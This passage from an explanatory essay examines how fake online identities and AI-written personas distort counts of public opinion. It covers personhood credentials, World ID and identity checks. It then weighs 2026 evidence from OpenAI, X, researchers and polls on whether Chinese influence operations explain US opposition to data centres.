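A site without a register can instead make each newcomer spend some resource, such as the computing power to solve a puzzle, but Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest user can still pass as ρ users, rounded down. If the site doesn't test all its users at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, an attack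 is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

Sampling addresses at random avoids the problem of fake participants because the pollster starts from a list that persona operators can't easily extend. On websites, the time needed to write posts once limited attackers, but language models have greatly reduced it.

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a way for websites to verify that users are real people without attaching a name to each post. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. A website learns only that the holder passed this check.

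In one design, the applicant's phone creates a secret number s, and the issuer signs a scrambled version of it without seeing s. To join a site, the phone calculates

pseudonym = H(s, site)

where H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The phone sends the pseudonym with a mathematical proof that it comes from a secret the issuer has signed. A second application to the same site produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse it. Another site receives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't use these pseudonyms to link the person's accounts.

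The credentials are meant to limit the number of AI personas. Adler and colleagues don't claim they would eliminate them, since a person could get credentials from several issuers or let an AI use one. If 40% of 1,000 real people support a proposal, 500 AI personas that also support it could raise apparent support to 60%. With one credential per person, each of those personas would require a different person's cooperation or stolen credential.

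### What has been deployed

World ID is the best-known attempt to build something similar at large scale. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A camera called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into a code, and the system checks that nobody has registered that code before. World ID launched publicly in 2023 and reached American cities in 2025. By then the company counted more than 10 million verified people, well under 1% of the world's population, so an observer who accepted only their posts would exclude almost everyone.

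Governments are building digital identity systems as well. A 2024 law requires European Union countries to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These wallets could be a basis for personhood credentials, but proving your identity online doesn't by itself limit you to one account.

X took a simpler step in November 2025, when it began to show the country or region where it believes each account is based. Users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American Trump supporters but were labeled as based in Eastern Europe, South Asia or Africa. The labels help with measuring American opinion, but they can be wrong for people who travel or use software that hides their location, and an operator can use the same software to disguise where an account is based. They also don't show whether one person runs many accounts. The network of 686 accounts that Linvill and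 Warren found in 2024 probably had an American operator, so correct labels would have made it look more authentic.

### What verification misses and whom it excludes

People can sell their credentials. In 2023, reporters found World ID accounts for sale for $30 or less. At $30 each, accounts for the 500 personas would cost $15,000, which is far more than the text they post but affordable for a company building a power plant. Litman found a similar market for survey accounts on Facebook, where people bought and sold MTurk worker identities. An issuer can cancel a stolen credential if its owner reports the theft, but someone who sold a credential has no reason to report it.

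An identity check can make survey data worse, as it did in the opt-in survey that Mercer analysed. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and searched for them in a database of American voters. Half refused, and others had no match, so the check discarded 64% of the sample. Among those who refused, 3% had said yes to at least 10 of the 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The people who withheld their names were mostly honest, and some of the bogus respondents passed, possibly by giving another person's details.

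A personhood credential wouldn't give the pollster anyone's name, so fewer people might refuse to take part. But to get one, they would still have to show a passport or have their eyes scanned, and people without documents may be unable to do so. World ID has also paid people in cryptocurrency to sign up, which attracts those who need the money. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data, and in 2025 Brazil's banned payments for iris scans.

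The resulting error can be as large as the one verification was supposed to remove. Suppose that 40% of a town supports the wind farm and that half of the residents get a credential. If support is 50% among residents with a credential and 30% among the rest, a count of verified voices shows 50% support. To produce the same result with personas, an operator would have to add 200 that support the wind farm to 1,000 real voices.

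People with unpopular values are most at risk when their names can be linked to their posts. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it discouraged lawful speech without clearly reducing illegal speech. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of a Korean portal and social network. Personhood credentials are designed to avoid creating such databases of names. But a dissident can't easily check that a phone or an issuer works as promised, and a mistake could put her in prison. If she stays silent, views like hers will be undercounted, as they are when harassment drives critics away.

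No credential can establish that the holder means what she posts. *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a real panel member who has an AI agent complete a survey and collects the payment. Someone with a valid credential could also post a model's praise for a wind farm for $5. The site would correctly count one person, but the post would express the payer's opinion. An operator can recruit 500 such people with an advertisement, but bribing a random sample of residents is much harder because the operator doesn't know whom the pollster will ask.

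## Opposition to data centres in the United States: one dispute checked against several kinds of evidence

In 2026, residents in many parts of the United States fought plans to build data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Some supporters of the plans blamed China for the opposition, and Chinese operators did run personas that attacked data centres. Polls, public meetings and online posts all provide evidence about how much of the opposition those personas explain.

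### Accusations before the evidence

In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). This theory was already circulating among technology investors. Capelouto (2026) had called it far-fetched on 5 May in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

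Burgum's claim was about money, which is a separate matter from fake accounts. Unlike a persona, a resident whose group takes a foreign donation is a real person who may believe what she says. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in Stratos, a huge data centre planned for Box Elder County in Utah, made both kinds of claim. Fortune (2026) reports that he said he had received tens of thousands of comments from the same batch of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. He also accused two Utah organisations, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies, of working for the Chinese government.

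Neither claim has held up well. DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms can see their users' IP addresses but outside researchers can't. It is therefore unclear how O'Leary's team could have traced the comments. The nonprofit's tax documents show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with his claim of millions from the Chinese Communist Party. A senior partner at Elevate told NPR that nobody paid the firm for its posts. The nonprofit made a fundraising video with a hammer and sickle in it. Deseret News (2026) reports that nonprofits O'Leary accused have since sued him.

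In early June, three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief them on foreign campaigns against American AI. They wrote that evidence "strongly suggests" such campaigns exist (Gizmodo, 2026). The reports they cited pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messages and shared ideology (E&E News, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). Overlapping messages alone are weak evidence of common control. On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton also asked the Justice Department to investigate, though his office acknowledged "valid concerns" about energy costs (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026).

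### Data Center Bandwagon

The best evidence of fake accounts came out the same day, in OpenAI's report on the operation it named "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments that would appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. The comments said that data centres were raising electricity costs for ordinary households.

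The users also requested comic strips based on a real article in a regional newspaper. Accounts on X posted the strips and comments beside links to real news stories. A reader who checked the links would have found nothing wrong, because the fake part was the complainer's identity.

The users asked ChatGPT to edit a work report describing plans for believable, everyday personas on Facebook that would interact with one another, with backup accounts in case the platform caught them. They had other jobs besides data centres, such as posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a YouTuber to criticise American policy.

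OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. The Category One rating in its report, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, appears in the part about the other campaign, Tech and Tariffs. OpenAI's separate page on this case, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), gives no rating. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign that the operation had influenced it.

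OpenAI has a large stake in the dispute. By August it was backing a $500 billion data centre in Ohio with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. It had a reason to make opposition look foreign, so its statements that the debate is legitimate and the operation failed are more credible.

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily took the opposite view in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026), which said that none of the allegations, including OpenAI's, came with evidence. That was untrue of OpenAI's report, which included screenshots of the posts and several of their hashtags.

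### The 200 accounts on X

On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) quotes X's statement that 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* reports that the accounts had names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson. X didn't say how many people had seen the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

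Darren Linvill of Clemson University took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database of posts by suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. He also recognised some of X's examples from OpenAI's report. The two announcements, 11 weeks apart, therefore describe at least partly the same operation, and anyone who took the second as a sign that the campaign was growing would have counted some of the same activity twice.

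Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. His search covered fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so people may have seen posts from the others, but X has the viewing figures and hasn't claimed that they did. It would be normal for such a campaign to go unseen. DiResta helped analyse six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections, and 84% of their 705,864 tweets had no likes.

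Adding 200,000 fake accounts distorts a count of voices far more than adding 200. If 10,000 real accounts discuss data centres and 60% of them are opposed, 200 fake opponents raise apparent opposition to 60.8%, while 200,000 raise it to 98%. Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, told Deseret News that the number of accounts working on data centres was "probably 200,000", but nothing X published supports that figure.

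Some fake local voices found an audience. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which repeatedly posts that data centres will harm the state, has 44,000 followers and is based in Bangladesh, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Industry groups presented posts like these as part of a Chinese effort, but admitted they couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies. 404 Media looked at similar state-themed pages full of AI-generated images, some with thousands of likes, and thought the owners wanted money from advertising and links. That explanation seems more likely, since opposition to data centres was already popular.

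*The #Americans*, a late-October report by the social media analysis company Graphika, describes three sets of accounts that posed as US voters before the midterms and links them to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network. This is further evidence of foreign attempts to influence voters, but accounts that imitate voters are weak evidence of what real voters think about data centres.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

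Polls reach people who never post about the subject. These are the main results reported in 2026.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, February and March | New data centres in the respondent's area | 49% opposed |
| Gallup, May | Data centres in the respondent's community | 71% opposed |
| Harvard/MIT, reported in June | Data centres in the respondent's area | 32% opposed, 40% in favour |
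| Deseret News/Hinckley Institute, about June | The Stratos project (Utah voters) | 60% opposed, 26% in favour |
| University of Pennsylvania, early August | New data centres in the respondent's area | 61% opposed |
| YouGov, August | Effect of new data centres on the country | 47% bad, 24% good |

The Gallup and Harvard/MIT results are 39 points apart on what looks like nearly the same question. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, or the pollsters may have worded the question differently. They may also have treated undecided people differently, since 28% of the Harvard/MIT sample took neither side. The level of opposition is therefore uncertain, but it is clearer that opposition has grown. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania found a 12-point rise between its two surveys.

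Fake respondents are a poor explanation for these results. YouGov's respondents volunteer, so AI agents could get into its sample. But real opinion would be evenly divided only if 23% of the sample were fakes who all answered "bad". That is a larger share of AI agents than Zhang, Walatka and colleagues estimated for any survey source they tested except MTurk, and those agents had no shared instruction about data centres.

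Bandwagon is also unlikely to have persuaded the real respondents. The posts Linvill found date from January, before either Pennsylvania survey, and apparently had no readers. A poll can't rule out that another campaign changed people's minds, but nobody has identified one with enough reach to explain a 12-point rise.

Votes are even harder to fake. In June, Utah voters voted out Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, who had rushed the Stratos project to approval. According to Deseret News, anger about the project contributed to his defeat. Voters weigh many issues, so the result doesn't measure opposition to data centres precisely, but it shows that the anger extended beyond social media.

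By August, The Next Web had reported more than 500 moratoriums, or temporary bans on building data centres. New York enacted a one-year pause, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze construction there. Abbott said he had acted on what his constituents told him and that his decision had nothing to do with China, though fake posts could in principle mislead a governor. New York's Democrats and a Texas Republican answer to very different voters, so their agreement is strong evidence of real opposition.

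Estimates of the money involved come from parties with reasons to prefer a large number. Food & Water Watch, which wants to show that protest works, says in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that communities defeated more than $130 billion of proposed projects in the first part of 2026. The House Republicans, who wanted to show that protest does damage, cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone.

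Residents have also turned up in large numbers at council meetings, and by July there had been protests in 42 states. This is good evidence that the opponents are real and care enough to show up, but much weaker evidence that they are a majority, as the Massachusetts housing meetings showed. The polls suggest that the crowds at data centre hearings are closer to wider opinion than the crowds at those housing meetings were.

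Electricity prices can show whether the main complaint about data centres has a basis, though not how many people oppose them. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 states and Washington, pays power plants in advance to be available when needed. The price it pays reached the permitted maximum of $333.44 per megawatt-day for 2027/2028, up from $28.92 for 2024/2025, and PJM still secured less capacity than its reliability target. Households eventually pay much of this cost. The price doesn't show how much of the increase is due to data centres, because it also depends on the supply of power plants.

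So the personas were spreading a complaint that had some truth in it, and X did not call their claims false. Other complaints are weaker, and Deseret News considers many of the worries about water outdated or inaccurate. But a count of public opinion should still include residents who oppose a project because of mistaken beliefs about water.

None of these sources provides much evidence about values. Two residents can answer "oppose" in a poll and vote for the same moratorium for different reasons. One who objects only to higher bills might accept a data centre that generates its own electricity, as Utah requires of large ones, but one who objects to AI itself would not.

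### Two opposite errors

A journalist who quoted "Patricia Robinson" on her electricity bill would have mistaken an operator in China for an American. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, made the opposite mistake when he wrote after X's announcement that the negative sentiment "started with China". Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, has repeatedly said China is partly behind the opposition, according to Alabama Daily News (2026). His claim is more cautious, but voters can't tell from it how small China's part might be.

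The two errors can distort a count equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 real accounts, 6,000 oppose data centres and 4,000 support them. An operator would have to add 2,000 fake supporters to make opinion look evenly divided. Someone who persuaded readers that 2,000 of the real opponents were bots would also produce an even split, with 4,000 on each side.

A false impression can also harm outsiders. X's screenshots showed personas sharing an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. The site's owner then had to tell the Washington Free Beacon that he had no connection with the accounts.

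Once people know that fakes exist, anyone who dislikes a piece of genuine evidence can call it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. It can exist even when the fakes have no audience. The Bandwagon posts that Linvill found had no engagement, but X's announcement about the wider network had 3.2 million views, and within a day politicians and investors were using it to explain a national movement.

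Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read about real political scandals and then about how the politician had supposedly responded. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

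These experiments concern politicians who deny their own misconduct, so they don't show that people will believe their fellow citizens are bots. The result for written reports is still a bad sign for online speech, most of which is text. Videos of a crowded council meeting may be harder to dismiss, although AI-generated video has improved a lot since the experiments. Distance probably matters too, because a resident of Box Elder County can ask her neighbours about Stratos, while an official in Washington has to rely on evidence that someone can call fake.

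People who make the accusation may sincerely believe it, in which case they mislead themselves. O'Leary blamed China in May, and by June he had agreed to shrink his project to a quarter of its original size because of opposition in Utah. Brett Guthrie, who led the House Republicans' request for a briefing, faces pressure over data centres in his Kentucky district, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. If he attributed that pressure to foreign accounts, he would misjudge his voters.
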